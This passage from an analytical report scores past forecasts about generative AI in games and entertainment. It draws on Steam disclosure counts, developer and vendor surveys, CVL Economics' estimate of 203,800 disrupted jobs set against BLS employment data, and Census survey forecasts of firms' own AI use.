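All three counts agree closely. In October 2026, 49.9% of new games declared AI, up from 26.4% a year earlier. fragwyz, whose count ran to July 2026, had extended the trend to about 50% of releases in 2027 or 2028, calling this a scenario and not a forecast. October's releases reached that level at least two months before the earliest date.

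What developers use AI for has changed less. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a tally by the analytics company Totally Human Media, sorts 17,797 games released since the rule began by declared use. 66% declared AI for 2D images, 29% for marketing assets, about 17% each for music and localisation, and 14% each for code and writing. Only 5% declared it for 3D models, 2% for animation and under 1% for level or world design. The figures in the Reddit count are similar, with art at 63%, and 8% of the games in that count used AI only on the store page.

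Gwertzman and Soslow expected AI models for every type of asset, and they thought it only a matter of time before generative techniques largely replaced the rule-based ones that studios use to build levels. So far, only 2D images have spread widely, to about 16% of all games released since Steam's disclosure rule began, while 3D models have reached 1.3% and level design 0.2%. These categories are rough because they depend on sorting games by what developers chose to write. According to fragwyz, the typical disclosure for an unsuccessful AI game is 13 words long, so a short note about "AI art" may leave out a good deal.

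The investors thought live generation would create new kinds of game. Of the more than 72,000 games released since January 2024, 389 use it, about 2% of those that declare AI. The share is higher among games that are not out yet, at 3.5%, so it may be growing. These games aren't necessarily a new genre, because a chatbot added to an ordinary role-playing game would also count.

### More games, but not clearly more viable ones

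Gwertzman and Soslow were right that the number of releases would rise. Releases were already growing by about 12% a year between 2017 and 2022, according to GaugeDB, and the same rate would have produced about 16,800 games in 2026. GaugeDB already lists 30,780. The earlier growth rate is approximate because GaugeDB is missing some older games whose store pages have gone, but the gap is too big for that to matter.

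Games that declare AI use account for most of the growth in Steam releases. On SteamDB's figures, releases rose by 11,145 between 2024 and 2026, and AI-declaring games accounted for 10,096 of that increase (91%). Other releases rose from 16,194 to 17,243. The AI share of the growth is 77% on GaugeDB's figures, and fragwyz estimated 60% to 90% depending on the period. Some of these games, such as NBA 2K27, would have been released even without AI.

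Other signs point to AI as the cause. Dent (2026), in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*, reports that Valve was trying to clear a backlog of approvals after a flood of new games, many of them made with AI. Harper (2026), in *Valve Forces Steam Devs To Play Their Own Games*, reports that developers now have to run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before Valve will review it. On itch.io, a store for independent games, new game pages rose from about 3,000 a day in early August 2026 to about 6,000 a day at the end of October, although 松本 notes that itch.io wouldn't confirm AI as the reason. At that pace the site would add more than two million pages a year. Lu and Guo's forecast of millions of new game-makers no longer sounds absurd, though one person can create many pages, and downloads and purchases on itch.io did not double.

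It is much harder to tell whether tiny studios are producing more *viable* games. In the Reddit count, 47% of 2026 releases with fewer than ten user reviews declared AI, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000. Part of that gap comes from timing, because autumn games were more likely to use AI than spring games and had also had less time to collect reviews. fragwyz avoided this problem by comparing games released in the same month. Those that declared AI were about 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, which fragwyz equates with about 3,000 sales. That ratio had not improved in two years.

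AI-declaring games could have more successes even with a lower success rate, since there are over five times as many of them as in 2024. fragwyz estimates that their share of sales rose from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026. But in a typical quarter, two hits earned between 45% and 79% of revenue from AI-declaring games, and nothing indicates that those hits came from studios of one or two people. Tech4Gamers' *Steam Sees Over 19K Game Releases This Year, Sets A New Record* (2025) reports that fewer games reached 100 reviews in 2025 than in 2024. That is also weak evidence, because the 2024 games had an extra year to collect reviews.

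GamesRadar+ cites the research firm Alinea Analytics, which found that only 17% of the games, demos and add-ons launched on Steam in November 2026 ever had more than ten people playing at once. Including add-ons probably lowers that share, since Steam normally counts their players under the main game. Even so, the investors' best prediction was probably their warning that more games would make it harder for any one of them to get noticed.

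### Games that don't declare their AI

Developers have good reasons not to disclose AI use on Steam's form. According to a GamesRadar+ headline, the Indie Game Awards took back prizes from the role-playing game Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 over its use of generative AI. McFerran's site, Steam Hype, reported in October 2026 that Jagex, the studio behind RuneScape, had admitted to using generative AI in a trailer but said it does not use the technology to create its games, artwork or creative assets. A trailer on a Steam store page would fall under Steam's current disclosure rule.

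Some developers disclose AI use long after release, 20 months later in the case of Crime Scene Cleaner. fragwyz found that these late disclosures clustered around January 2026, when Valve rewrote the disclosure wording, which suggests that the change prompted publishers to review their catalogues. Some of the rise in total disclosures therefore comes from older games being labelled late. This affects the yearly shares for 2024 and 2025 more than the share for 2026.

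Some games may also have lost their AI labels. In mid-2025, Video Games Chronicle reported Totally Human's count of nearly 8,000 released games with AI disclosures. GaugeDB now lists only about 6,300 released before 2026, even though that count covers another half-year of releases. Developers who had used AI only for code may have removed the label after the rewrite. The gap could also exist because GaugeDB can't check adult-only games, which require a signed-in account, and Totally Human may have included them.

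The extent of under-reporting is a guess. If one in ten of the undeclared games released in 2026 contained AI-generated content, the true share would be about 47% instead of the declared 42%. If one in three did, it would be 61%. Either way, under-reporting strengthens Steam's evidence that a large share of new games contain AI-generated content, but it is not evidence that AI does a large share of the work.

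Public hostility can also stop studios from using the tools at all. PCGamesN reports that Larian, the studio making the role-playing game Divinity, faced a backlash over its use of generative AI in early development and then ruled it out even for concept art. Bain and the investors had both treated concept art as the use that was already established.

### Why vendor surveys find much higher use

Surveys paid for by companies that sell AI give very different results. Google Cloud's *90% of Games Developers Already Using AI in Workflows* (2025) is based on an online survey of 615 adults working in game development in the United States, South Korea, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The Harris Poll ran the survey for the company in June and July 2025. A few months later, 36% of GDC's respondents said they used generative AI in their jobs.

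The choice of countries can explain only part of the difference. GDC's November 2026 figures imply that about 38% of its American respondents used the tools. If Americans in Google's sample used them at that rate, and everyone in the other four countries used them, Americans could make up no more than 16% of the sample for the overall figure to reach 90%. Google may well have reached a different kind of developer than GDC did in each country. GDC draws heavily on people who attend its conference and includes many independents, and people who are angry about AI may be more willing to fill in its questionnaire.

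The wording probably matters more. GDC asks whether respondents use "generative AI tools" as part of their job, while Google's headline is about using AI "in workflows", which a respondent could reasonably take to mean anything in the studio's process, including older kinds of automation. The task figures also fit this explanation. TechIntelPro's *90% of Game Developers Use AI, Google Cloud Study Finds* (2025) gives 47% for playtesting, 45% for localisation and 44% for code generation. The code figure is about two and a half times GDC's 17%, but the playtesting figure is about six times GDC's 8% for testing and debugging. TechIntelPro describes these as tasks that AI "accelerates", so respondents may have been naming places where AI helps studios in general, rather than tasks they used it for themselves.

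Google has an interest in selling AI, but it could get a high number without Harris faking anything, by choosing a broad question and putting the most striking answer in the headline. Google Cloud introduced its report with questions about new careers, companies and kinds of gameplay before it got to concerns. GDC's figure is the better guide to the share of individuals who use generative AI in their own work. Google's may be closer to the share of developers whose studios use some kind of AI somewhere in the process.

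The two groups also disagree about whether AI will cut costs. According to Game Industry Library, a site that summarises industry reports, 94% of developers in Google's survey expected AI to lower development costs over the next three years, or by mid-2028. In Bain's survey two years earlier, 20% of executives expected savings. Better tools could explain some of the difference, but hardly most of it, and no public figures on studio costs yet show which group is right.

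### The verdict in December 2026

Bain's headline forecast is not yet due. Its direction is about right, since use has grown, but how accurate its size is depends on the measure. By share of games, it has practically come true almost two years before the window opens, with 49.9% of October's Steam releases declaring AI. By share of people, 40% of GDC's respondents used the tools in November 2026, four points more than in January. At that pace, the figure would pass half around late 2028 or the first half of 2029, just inside the window. Nobody has measured the share of work done with AI, which is the most natural meaning of "manage". Bain could make the forecast testable by asking the same executives what share of their studios' hours or output involves AI, and it should do so before 2028.

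The executives doubted that AI would relieve a shortage of staff. They were about right, but for a reason they didn't foresee, because the shortage ended anyway. By January 2026, 28% of GDC's respondents had been laid off in the past two years, and almost half of them had not found another job. Few of the companies that cut jobs had given AI as a reason. The executives' forecast on costs can't be scored.

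The investors' forecast that releases would rise was about right on direction and probably on cause. Their forecast for programming was too low, at least if use is a fair sign of disruption, because developers adopted AI faster for code than for art. Their forecast of new kinds of game has been too high so far, but it had no deadline, so they can still say those games are coming. Their claims about viable tiny studios and nearly free content can't be scored, because none of the Steam counts include team size or development cost.

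## Entertainment executives' forecast of 203,800 disrupted jobs by 2026

The creative-economy consulting firm CVL Economics estimated in *Future Unscripted* (2024) that generative AI would disrupt 203,800 US entertainment jobs by 2026, or 16.1% of the total. Bain's executives and the a16z investors gave no figure for jobs. Since the survey behind CVL's estimate, US film and video production has lost about a fifth of its payroll jobs. That loss appears to fit the forecast, but there is little evidence that AI caused it.

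### Who answered, and who paid

CVL surveyed 300 managers between 17 November and 22 December 2023: 120 in film, television and animation, 60 in music, 45 in games, 30 in broadcasting, 30 in publishing and 15 in streaming and social media. About a third were middle managers, and the rest were senior or C-suite executives. Half worked for companies with at least 500 employees, and only 25 worked for companies with fewer than 50. CVL's figures imply that the average film or television workplace has about 14 employees, so the sample leans heavily toward large companies.

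Four artists' groups commissioned the study: the Animation Guild (a union with more than 5,000 members), the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation. Brandon Jarratt, a guild board member, said the union would use the results to plan its bargaining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Which entertainment jobs are most likely to be disrupted by AI?* A high estimate of disrupted jobs was useful to the sponsors. The answers came from managers rather than the sponsors, but managers have their own reasons to exaggerate, such as wanting to seem up to date.

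One result suggests that some executives overstated how much generative AI had already affected jobs. In the survey, 75% said it had helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. But only 25% said their company had a generative AI programme in place, and another 47% said it was planning one or in the early stages. Even if every company in both groups had already cut jobs, that would account for only 72% of responses. Staff can use a chatbot without a formal programme, which may explain some of the gap. It's still hard to believe that three-quarters of entertainment divisions had reorganised jobs around generative AI a year after ChatGPT came out, and managers who exaggerate a technology's effects so far will probably exaggerate its future effects too.

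### How the answers became a job count

According to the report's appendix, CVL asked managers whether they expected generative AI to consolidate job titles in their division over the next three years, replace them, or do neither. Almost two-thirds expected consolidation or replacement. CVL then asked what percentage of jobs they expected to be affected and which occupations would be hit hardest. It used the answers to calculate a "displacement score" for each industry, and combined the scores with official employment counts, data on the skills each occupation requires, and job postings.

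CVL didn't publish the scores, the formula or the average percentage that managers gave, so nobody outside the firm can reproduce the 203,800. The simplest version of the calculation would multiply the share of managers who expected an effect by the average share of jobs they expected it to reach. If those shares were 65% and 25%, the result would be about 16% of jobs, the same as CVL's overall figure. The real calculation was more complicated, but most of the estimate must still come from managers' guesses about their own divisions.

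| Industry | Payroll jobs, 2023 | Disrupted by 2026 | Share | Managers surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and animation | 555,000 | 118,500 | 21.4% | 150 |
| Games | 390,500 | 52,400 | 13.4% | 60 |
| Music | 21,300 | 1,800 | 8.4% | 60 |
| Remainder, mainly publishing | about 300,000 | 31,100 | about 10% | 30 |
| Total | about 1,270,000 | 203,800 | 16.1% | 300 |

CVL didn't report the remainder left after subtracting the three industries it covered in detail. It also counted broadcasters' answers as film and those of streaming and social media managers as games, so a quarter of the "games" respondents didn't work in games. With 60 respondents, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points even if the sample is random, and CVL doesn't indicate that this one was.

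Expected disruption also didn't rise consistently with adoption across the three industries. CVL attributed the low figure for music to fewer music companies having adopted generative AI. But games had the highest adoption, at 87%, and a much lower expected disruption rate than film, where adoption was 69%. CVL noted this but said only that game leaders didn't foresee as much consolidation. People who had used the tools more may have had a more modest view of them, but responses from 60 managers aren't enough to establish this.

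CVL's definition of a disrupted job includes elimination, but the answers it lists in the appendix cover only consolidation and replacement. The 203,800 figure also counts only existing jobs. Although 94% of the managers expected generative AI to create new roles or titles, CVL did not estimate how many, so the figure could be compatible with no net job loss.

### How "disrupted" became "lost"

CVL wrote in its conclusion that 204,000 disrupted jobs didn't necessarily mean 204,000 lost ones. Elsewhere it was less careful, calling the same jobs "displaced" and "adversely affected" and writing of "inevitable job losses". A journalist who read only the summary could easily have mistaken the forecast for a layoff count.

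Some reporters kept the distinction. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, wrote that the jobs would be "significantly disrupted" and noted that the figure left out freelancers. The Los Angeles Times also defined the term, but changed its meaning considerably by describing AI as consolidating, replacing or eliminating a job's tasks, where CVL's definition refers to the job itself.

C21Media's *Generative AI revolution could impact 200,000-plus jobs in US, survey suggests* went further, saying in its opening that the jobs would be "lost or severely affected". Nairametrics, a Nigerian business site, reported that AI would cause more job losses in film and animation than in other industries. TVBEurope kept to "impacted" but assigned almost all 204,000 jobs to film and television in California, where CVL's figure was 39,500. By September 2025, PodRocket had titled a podcast episode *204,000 Film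 Jobs Will Disappear by 2026*. CVL never said that all 204,000 jobs would disappear, and about 42% of them were outside its film, television and animation group.

The podcast's version can be checked against employment statistics, but CVL's own can't, because no agency counts jobs that have had enough of their tasks affected to qualify as disrupted. The sensible approach is therefore to test CVL's forecast generously, by treating any large fall in payroll jobs as possible support and then examining what caused it.

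### Film employment since the forecast

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts payroll jobs, as CVL did, so its figures suit this test. Its *Picture this* (2026) reports that US film and video production had 227,800 jobs in December 2023, when CVL finished its survey, and 185,200 in February 2026. The loss of 42,600 jobs, or 19%, is close to the 21.4% that CVL expected to be disrupted in film, television and animation.

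The match depends a good deal on where the comparison starts.

| Starting month | Production jobs | Change to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, the peak | 289,100 | −36% |
| October 2023, with actors on strike | 204,100 | −9% |
| December 2023, end of CVL's survey | 227,800 | −19% |
| February 2024, the high point after the strikes | 232,800 | −20% |

December 2023 is the fairest starting point for CVL's forecast, but the end point is uncertain. The Bureau's February figure was preliminary, and the figure for January 2026 was 15,000 higher, at 200,200. Ending the comparison in January would make the loss 12%.

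The match also depends on counting only production jobs. CVL put the film, television and animation industry at 555,000 jobs, more than twice as many as in the Bureau's production series. If cinemas are included, which lost almost no jobs, the Bureau's total fell 12.5%, from 345,300 in December 2023 to 302,100 in February 2026. Production lost 42,600 jobs, about a third of the 118,500 that CVL expected to be disrupted.

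More recent figures cover a wider industry that includes sound recording. TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026) gives 337,400 jobs for March 2026, down from 350,700 a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* profile puts October 2026 at 328,400, also preliminary. If the whole decline from February to October came from film production, production jobs would be down about 23% since December 2023. Unemployment among people whose last job was in the industry rose from 7.9% in July to 19.3% in October. That rate comes from a household survey that includes few film workers, so it can swing a lot from month to month, but it doesn't suggest a recovery.

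In December 2025, FRED's *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* (2025), a page on the St. Louis Fed's data site, showed 392,000 jobs for November. The 2026 version showed 349,500 for the same month. The first figure is seasonally adjusted and the second isn't, but most of the gap probably comes from the Bureau's yearly revision, which corrects its sample-based estimates using fuller employer records. The gap is about as large as the entire loss in film production since CVL's survey, so checking the forecast with a starting figure from one release and an ending figure from another could show a large loss or none at all.

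These counts exclude freelancers, and CVL warned that including them would raise its number. FRED's *Employment for Information* (2026) provides a partial check because its yearly index for film and video includes unincorporated self-employed people as well as employees. The index fell from 92.1 in 2023 to 84.1 in 2025, or about 9%. Payroll jobs in production and cinemas fell by about 10% between the same two years, so the number of self-employed people doesn't seem to have fallen any faster than the number of employees. But the index counts people and jobs, not income, so a freelancer who gets half as much work still counts in full.

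### What else was shrinking film production

The timing is the simplest argument against AI as the main cause of the job losses. Production employment peaked in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and fell by 61,300 before CVL had finished its survey, more than it fell in the next 26 months. Between November 2022 and January 2023 it fell by 52,600, before either Hollywood strike had started. No studio could have replaced workers that quickly with a newly released chatbot, and the video tools of the time were much too crude.

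Productivity statistics give some support to the view that AI has replaced labour. In film and sound recording, output per hour of work rose by 21% in 2023 and 6.7% in 2024, and in 2024 output fell by only 1.4% while labour input fell by 6.5%. Successful automation could produce this pattern, but so could a strike, because studios can go on selling finished films while nobody is making new ones. Most of the productivity gain came in 2023, the strike year, and the figures stop before 2025, when the tools were better. They are consistent with some AI effect in 2024 but don't show one.

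Otis College instead attributes the job losses to a fall in production and to California's high costs. Streaming companies spent heavily on new shows during the "Peak TV" years, but subscriber revenue didn't cover the cost, so studios cut budgets and produced much less. California was hit harder because prices there are about 11% above the national average and housing costs are more than 50% higher. This explanation fits the timing of the losses far better than AI does. But Otis didn't estimate how many jobs were lost to each cause, so its case rests partly on ruling AI out.

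Press reports often blame AI for job losses on little evidence. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* (2026) linked studios' use of AI tools to the loss of 6,700 film and sound jobs in Los Angeles County in the year to May 2026, but the employment data it cited don't record why the jobs were lost.

### How Otis tested for AI

Otis used a method called shift-share analysis, which splits a change in employment into three parts. Take an industry in California that starts with E jobs. Let n be the growth rate of all US jobs, i the growth rate of that industry across the US, and c its growth rate in California. Then:

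- national effect = E × n
- industry effect = E × (i − n)
- regional effect = E × (c − i)

The three effects add up to E × c, the actual change in jobs. Suppose the industry starts with 100,000 jobs in California, total US employment grows by 3%, and the industry shrinks by 10% nationally and 20% in California. The national effect is +3,000 jobs, the industry effect is −13,000 and the regional effect is −10,000, for a total of −20,000.

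Otis assigned 57,000 of California's 114,000 lost creative jobs to the regional effect. This breakdown divides up the losses but can't identify their cause, because the industry effect would include any jobs that AI destroyed in every state.

AI is a weak explanation for the regional half. California businesses use AI about as much as businesses elsewhere, so it is unclear why AI would hurt the state more. Otis also compared each creative sector's exposure to AI with how its California jobs had done against the national trend. The least exposed sectors did worst, the opposite of what we would expect if California firms were replacing people with AI faster than other firms. But the comparison covers only nine sectors, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

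Otis's breakdown of the 57,000 is also inconsistent. Otis reports that California-specific losses were largest in creative goods and independent artists (4,500 each), fashion (4,100) and new media (4,000). These total 17,100, which leaves 39,900 for the other five sectors, or an average of about 8,000 each. At least one of those five must have lost more than any of the four named. The most likely one is film, television and sound, where employment in the state fell by 29.6%, but Otis gives no California-specific figure for it.

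AI could be behind the industry half only if it were cutting creative jobs nationwide, and the most important evidence on that is Otis's comparison of occupations. Otis ranked occupations by exposure to AI and found that employment in the most exposed quarter grew. Writers, artists and software developers gained jobs after ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers, whose work is much harder to automate, lost them. Since 2019, exposed occupations have had two to three times as many job postings as less exposed ones, and that gap hasn't narrowed. This is close to the opposite of what one would expect if AI were eliminating creative work on a large scale.

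The exposure ratings have weaknesses, particularly for film. One of the three ratings measures the share of tasks that language models could do, and another dates from 2021, before the current image and video generators. Both may therefore understate the competition that a compositor (who merges separate images into one shot) or a 3D modeller faces from those generators. The occupational categories are also broad. Software developers are a large group, and new media accounts for 25% of California's creative jobs against 19% for film, television and sound, so growth in software could hide losses among storyboard artists, for example.

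Otis also doesn't make entirely clear whose jobs it counted. Its findings describe the exposed occupations as California jobs, but its method notes describe national trends from the Current Population Survey, a household survey. That survey includes self-employed people, whom the employer records behind the 114,000 figure leave out. However, CVL had considered using it for its own study and judged the sample too small for detailed analysis.

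Otis's interviews support the statistics but are weak evidence on their own. None of the 20-odd people interviewed said AI had replaced an entire role. However, they worked in post-production, visual effects, animation, motion graphics and software, and people AI had driven out of those trades were less likely to be interviewed. CVL expected entry-level jobs to suffer most. Otis reported that junior roles such as assistant editor might shrink, but that this wasn't yet happening at scale.

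Otis has good evidence that AI didn't cause most of the decline in California. But its flat statement that AI "isn't responsible" goes too far, because these tests could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points in film.

### Layoffs in games

CVL forecast that 52,400 games jobs would be disrupted. No official count can test this, because US payroll statistics don't separate game studios from other software companies. Layoffs have been heavy, with 33% of US respondents to GDC's January 2026 survey saying they had been laid off in the previous two years.

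GDC asked people affected by layoffs in the past year what reasons the company had given, and let them choose up to three. Only 6% chose automation or AI, the same share as for mergers and for tariffs or rising costs. Budget cuts and market conditions each got 38%, cancelled projects 32% and a change of strategy 31%.

If 33% of the 390,500 people CVL counts in the games industry were laid off, and employers cited AI for 6% of those layoffs, that is about 7,700 people, roughly a seventh of CVL's forecast of 52,400. This estimate is rough because the survey may attract people with a grievance, the 6% comes from one year's layoffs but is applied to two years, and employers may not have disclosed AI's role. Even if the true share were three times as high, the total would be about 23,000, less than half the forecast.

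Workers mentioned AI more readily than their employers did. GDC collected more than 1,200 written comments on the causes of the layoffs, and AI adoption came up often enough for GDC to list it along with mismanagement, greed and tariffs. A business director in Washington state wrote that they had already lost a job to AI and knew countless others who had. A programmer in India wrote that investors wanted their money back from games so that they could put it into generative AI. If that is common, people in games are losing jobs because of AI even though it isn't doing their work. CVL's method would not count these losses, because it started from the tasks that AI could take over.

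### The forecasts about tasks

CVL also asked managers which uses of generative AI they expected over the next three years. The most common answers were sound design and 3D assets (models of characters, objects and scenery), at 47% each, followed by realistic voices (46%), foreign-language dubbing (44%), storyboard artwork (38%), help with writing code (34%), film and television scripts (31%) and game dialogue (28%).

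It's unclear whether these percentages forecast adoption or capability. CVL labels the chart as how firms "expect to use" generative AI, but writes in its summary that 47% of leaders thought the technology would be *effective* at sound design and 3D assets. A manager might expect AI to make good 3D models by 2026 and still not plan to use it.

The order of CVL's list was largely wrong as a forecast of adoption in games. Code came near the bottom, but by January 2026 GDC's respondents were more than twice as likely to use AI for code as for assets of any kind. On Steam, developers declare AI-made 2D images far more often than 3D models. Sound design has no comparable figure, although about 4% of Steam games declare AI music.

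The artists who commissioned the study would have forecast this better than the executives did. Nicole Hendrix, co-founder of the Concept Art Association, told the Los Angeles Times that she was really surprised to see 3D modelling so high. Her co-founder, Rachel Meinerding, said they had expected the most disruption where tools like ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were already in use. Their expectation matches what happened in games by 2026 quite well.

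Film managers were better at forecasting which stage of production would use generative AI than which tasks. Of the film companies that had started using it or planned to, 80% were using it or planned to use it in post-production, more than in any earlier stage. Otis's interviewees later named several post-production tasks that AI handles reliably, such as removing wires from a shot, logging footage and rotoscoping (tracing around a moving object frame by frame). These tasks are tedious, have a clear right answer, and are narrower than the categories CVL had offered its respondents, such as "writing film or TV scripts" and "creating realistic synthetic actors".

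Union contracts probably affected the answers as well. Adam Fowler, a founding partner of CVL, suspected that managers rated writing and acting as less vulnerable because the writers' and actors' unions had just won limits on AI in their 2023 strikes. If he was right, the answers reflected what managers thought they would be allowed to do as well as what they thought the tools could do.

### A close number and a doubtful cause

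No one can score the size of CVL's forecast of 203,800 disrupted jobs, even after it falls due at the end of December 2026, because CVL never explained how to identify a disrupted job. The direction is about right in the weak sense that AI has changed the tasks in many entertainment jobs. The timing can't be scored without a way to measure the size.

The popular version of the forecast, that 204,000 film jobs would disappear, was too high. Film production lost 42,600 payroll jobs between CVL's survey and February 2026, and perhaps 53,000 by October. CVL's percentage for film is close to the percentage fall in production jobs, but the two percentages describe industries of very different sizes.

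The forecast probably far overestimated how many jobs AI would disrupt. Most of the decline in film production since 2022 came before CVL published anything, the occupations most exposed to AI grew, and few game companies blamed AI for their layoffs. A forecaster in late 2023 who ignored AI and expected studios to keep cutting budgets would have predicted the fall in film jobs about as accurately and explained it better.

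## Film and media firms' own forecasts in the US Census survey

CVL asked entertainment managers once about the next three years. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has repeatedly asked firms, including film companies, publishers and broadcasters, whether they use AI now and whether they expect to in the next six months. Readers can therefore check a forecast against the same survey's results half a year later.

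### How the survey works

The U.S. Census Bureau divides its sample into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks. According to a Bureau flyer, each firm answers once every 12 weeks for a year. Firms can answer yes, no or do not know to each question. The forecast is the share that answers yes to the question about the next six months.

The survey covers AI of every kind, so it is only a loose test of forecasts about generative AI. The Bureau's definition includes voice recognition and image processing, so a film company could count as a user because of software older than ChatGPT. Respondents may also not know their company's plans. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the Bureau tested the questions, some respondents worked in accounting and were unfamiliar with the technical side.

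The forecast includes firms that already use AI. In Bonney and colleagues' sample from early 2024, 52% of the firms expecting to use AI were already using it and 43% were not. Including current users makes the forecast easier to get right, since most of them keep using AI. But about one user in seven expected to stop within six months, and 23% of all firms didn't know whether they would be using AI, more than three times the share that said they would.

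Boettcher (2024), in *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, notes that the survey leaves out tax-exempt bodies, which would include many theatres and orchestras. A company with sites in several sectors counts in the national total but not in any sector's, so Disney, which has both film studios and theme parks, would probably be missing from the film figures. The Bureau also doesn't give large firms a higher chance of selection, so the film figures mostly describe small, specialised companies.

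### Forecasts across the whole economy

National figures allow at least four checks. A positive error means the forecast was too high. The last column shows the error of the no-change baseline.

| Asked | Using AI then | Expected in six months | Using AI later | Forecast error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% | +0.9 | −1.7 |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 5.9% | +0.7 | −0.5 |
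| Early 2025 | 7.4% | about 9% | 9.2% | about 0 | −1.8 |
| November 2025 | 17.3% | about 21% | just over 21% | about 0 | about −4 |

The first two forecasts come from Bonney and colleagues. The 5.9% outcome is for the third quarter of 2024 and comes from PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs: Just 6.1% of American Companies Using AI*. The forecast for 2025 comes from Allen's Federal Reserve note, and the usage figures for that year are quarterly averages that Goldman Sachs calculated and Fortune (2025) reported. The last row uses the broader question that, in November 2025, replaced the one about producing goods or services. It combines figures from Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group think tank, with an outcome from the news site TechInformed.

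The firms' forecasts missed by about half a percentage point on average and were slightly too high. The no-change baseline missed by about two points and was always too low. GDC's developers did worse than that baseline in both years, so firms asked about the next six months forecast adoption clearly better than developers who said their workplaces were interested.

Four checks are a small sample, but economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), another federal statistics agency, have compared firms' forecasts with actual use over the longer series. The BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* summarises their findings. Firms' predictions were within 2 points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations.

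In the underlying paper, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels call this a learning curve. That may be right, but the recent good results cover only a short time, and the BEA wants a longer series before confirming the trend. TechInformed's account of the paper gives smaller numbers for 2023 than the Census economists reported. It says firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter and that it grew by 14%, whereas the first row of the table implies expected growth of 70% and actual growth of 46%. In both versions, firms expected much more growth than occurred.

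The best evidence of forecasting skill comes from Goldschlag, who compared each forecast with actual use six months later. The share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still growing at its old pace. Actual use began to rise faster at the start of 2025, about when firms had forecast it would. Neither the no-change baseline nor an extension of the existing trend would have predicted this acceleration.

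Firms' plans to start using AI were still a weak predictor of whether they did. In the early 2024 sample, about 5.0% of firms used AI and another 2.8% didn't but expected to. By the third quarter, 5.9% used it, so adoption grew by (5.9 − 5.0)/2.8, or about 32%, of what the planners expected. The equivalent rate for GDC's interested workplaces in 2025 was 20%. The overall forecast looked accurate largely because half of the firms it counted were already using AI.

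### Film, publishing and broadcasting

Film firms' forecasts are much harder to score. The Bureau publishes data for industries as narrow as motion picture and sound recording, but it suppresses some figures, and those it releases are erratic. VIP+'s *AI Adoption in Entertainment Shows Some Gains*, based on Goldman Sachs's analysis of the survey, puts film and sound at 14.3% in October 2023, rising 1.6 points by March 2024. But CVL Economics, citing the same survey, gives 26.1% for 4 to 17 December 2023.

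Film companies probably did not nearly double their use of AI in two months and then give most of it up by spring. Chance is a better explanation for the swing than the definition of AI that the Bureau added to the questionnaire on 23 October 2023. The definition might have prompted more firms to say yes, but it was still there in March, so it would not explain the fall. If 100 film firms answered in one round and the true rate was 16%, the margin of error would be about seven points even with perfect sampling. A six-month forecast for film can look badly wrong, or exactly right, because of which firms happened to reply.

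The Information sector is a steadier test, but it is only a proxy for the creative industries because it includes software, telecoms and web hosting as well as film and sound, publishing and broadcasting. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) lists it as the sector with the highest AI use when the series began. Goldschlag puts the standard error of sector figures at about 1 to 3 percentage points.

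Around the start of 2024, 18.1% of Information firms used AI and 21.5% expected to be using it by the autumn. Actual use that autumn was probably well below the forecast. PYMNTS reported that AI use in the sector declined in late 2024. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025) gives an average of 15.6% for September 2023 to April 2025, so use is unlikely to have stayed above 20% for long. If use was still 18.1% in the autumn, the forecast was 3.4 points too high, and if it was at Malik's average, about six points too high.

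The sector's next forecast was closer but again too high. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers December 2025 to early May 2026. At the end of that period, 39.7% of Information firms used AI and about 42% expected to. Neither figure had changed much in six months, so firms had forecast about 42% in December, about two points above actual use in early May.

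Across the two checks, Information firms' forecasts were three to four points too high on average. The no-change baseline would have been more accurate both times, the reverse of the national result. This may be because firms with an obvious use for AI adopted it early, and the rest overestimated how soon they would follow. But early adoption doesn't always lead to overestimates. In professional services and finance, where use is also high, firms surveyed in late 2025 expected less growth than they reported by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed.

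Film companies' forecasts probably erred in the same direction as those of the rest of the sector. VIP+ reports that only firms in the computing and information industries were more likely to be planning to use AI within six months. The share of film companies using AI rose by less than two percentage points between October 2023 and March 2024, though most of their plans were not due until after March.

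The performing arts belong to a different sector, Arts, Entertainment and Recreation, which also includes sports and amusement parks. Its rate was 4.1% in both October 2023 and March 2024. VIP+ suggests that the Hollywood strikes may partly explain this. That seems doubtful, because film and television producers are in the Information sector, and their use of AI rose over the same months.

### The new question and film's jump to 43%

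Otis College reproduces Census figures showing AI use at 46% in publishing, 43% in film and sound, 41% in broadcasting, and 19% in performing arts and sports. Otis dates the table to 2024, but the figures must be later because they include a 20% rate for all US firms, and the 2024 rate was about 6%. Otis's text also gives the date as late 2025 and quotes the new "any of its business functions" wording. The national rate was 17.3% in November 2025 and between 17% and 20% from December to May, so the figures probably date from the end of 2025 or the first months of 2026.

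The rise in film from 26.1% to 43% therefore starts from an unreliable figure and spans a change in the survey question. National figures give a rough idea of how much the wording matters. In September 2025, 10% of firms used AI under the old question, and in November 17.3% did under the new one, a jump of 7.3 points. According to Allen's note, AI use grew by 3.9 points in the year before the change, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace, real growth would account for about 0.7 points of the jump and the new wording for the other 6.6, or 90%. Even if growth had doubled, the wording would still explain more than 80%.

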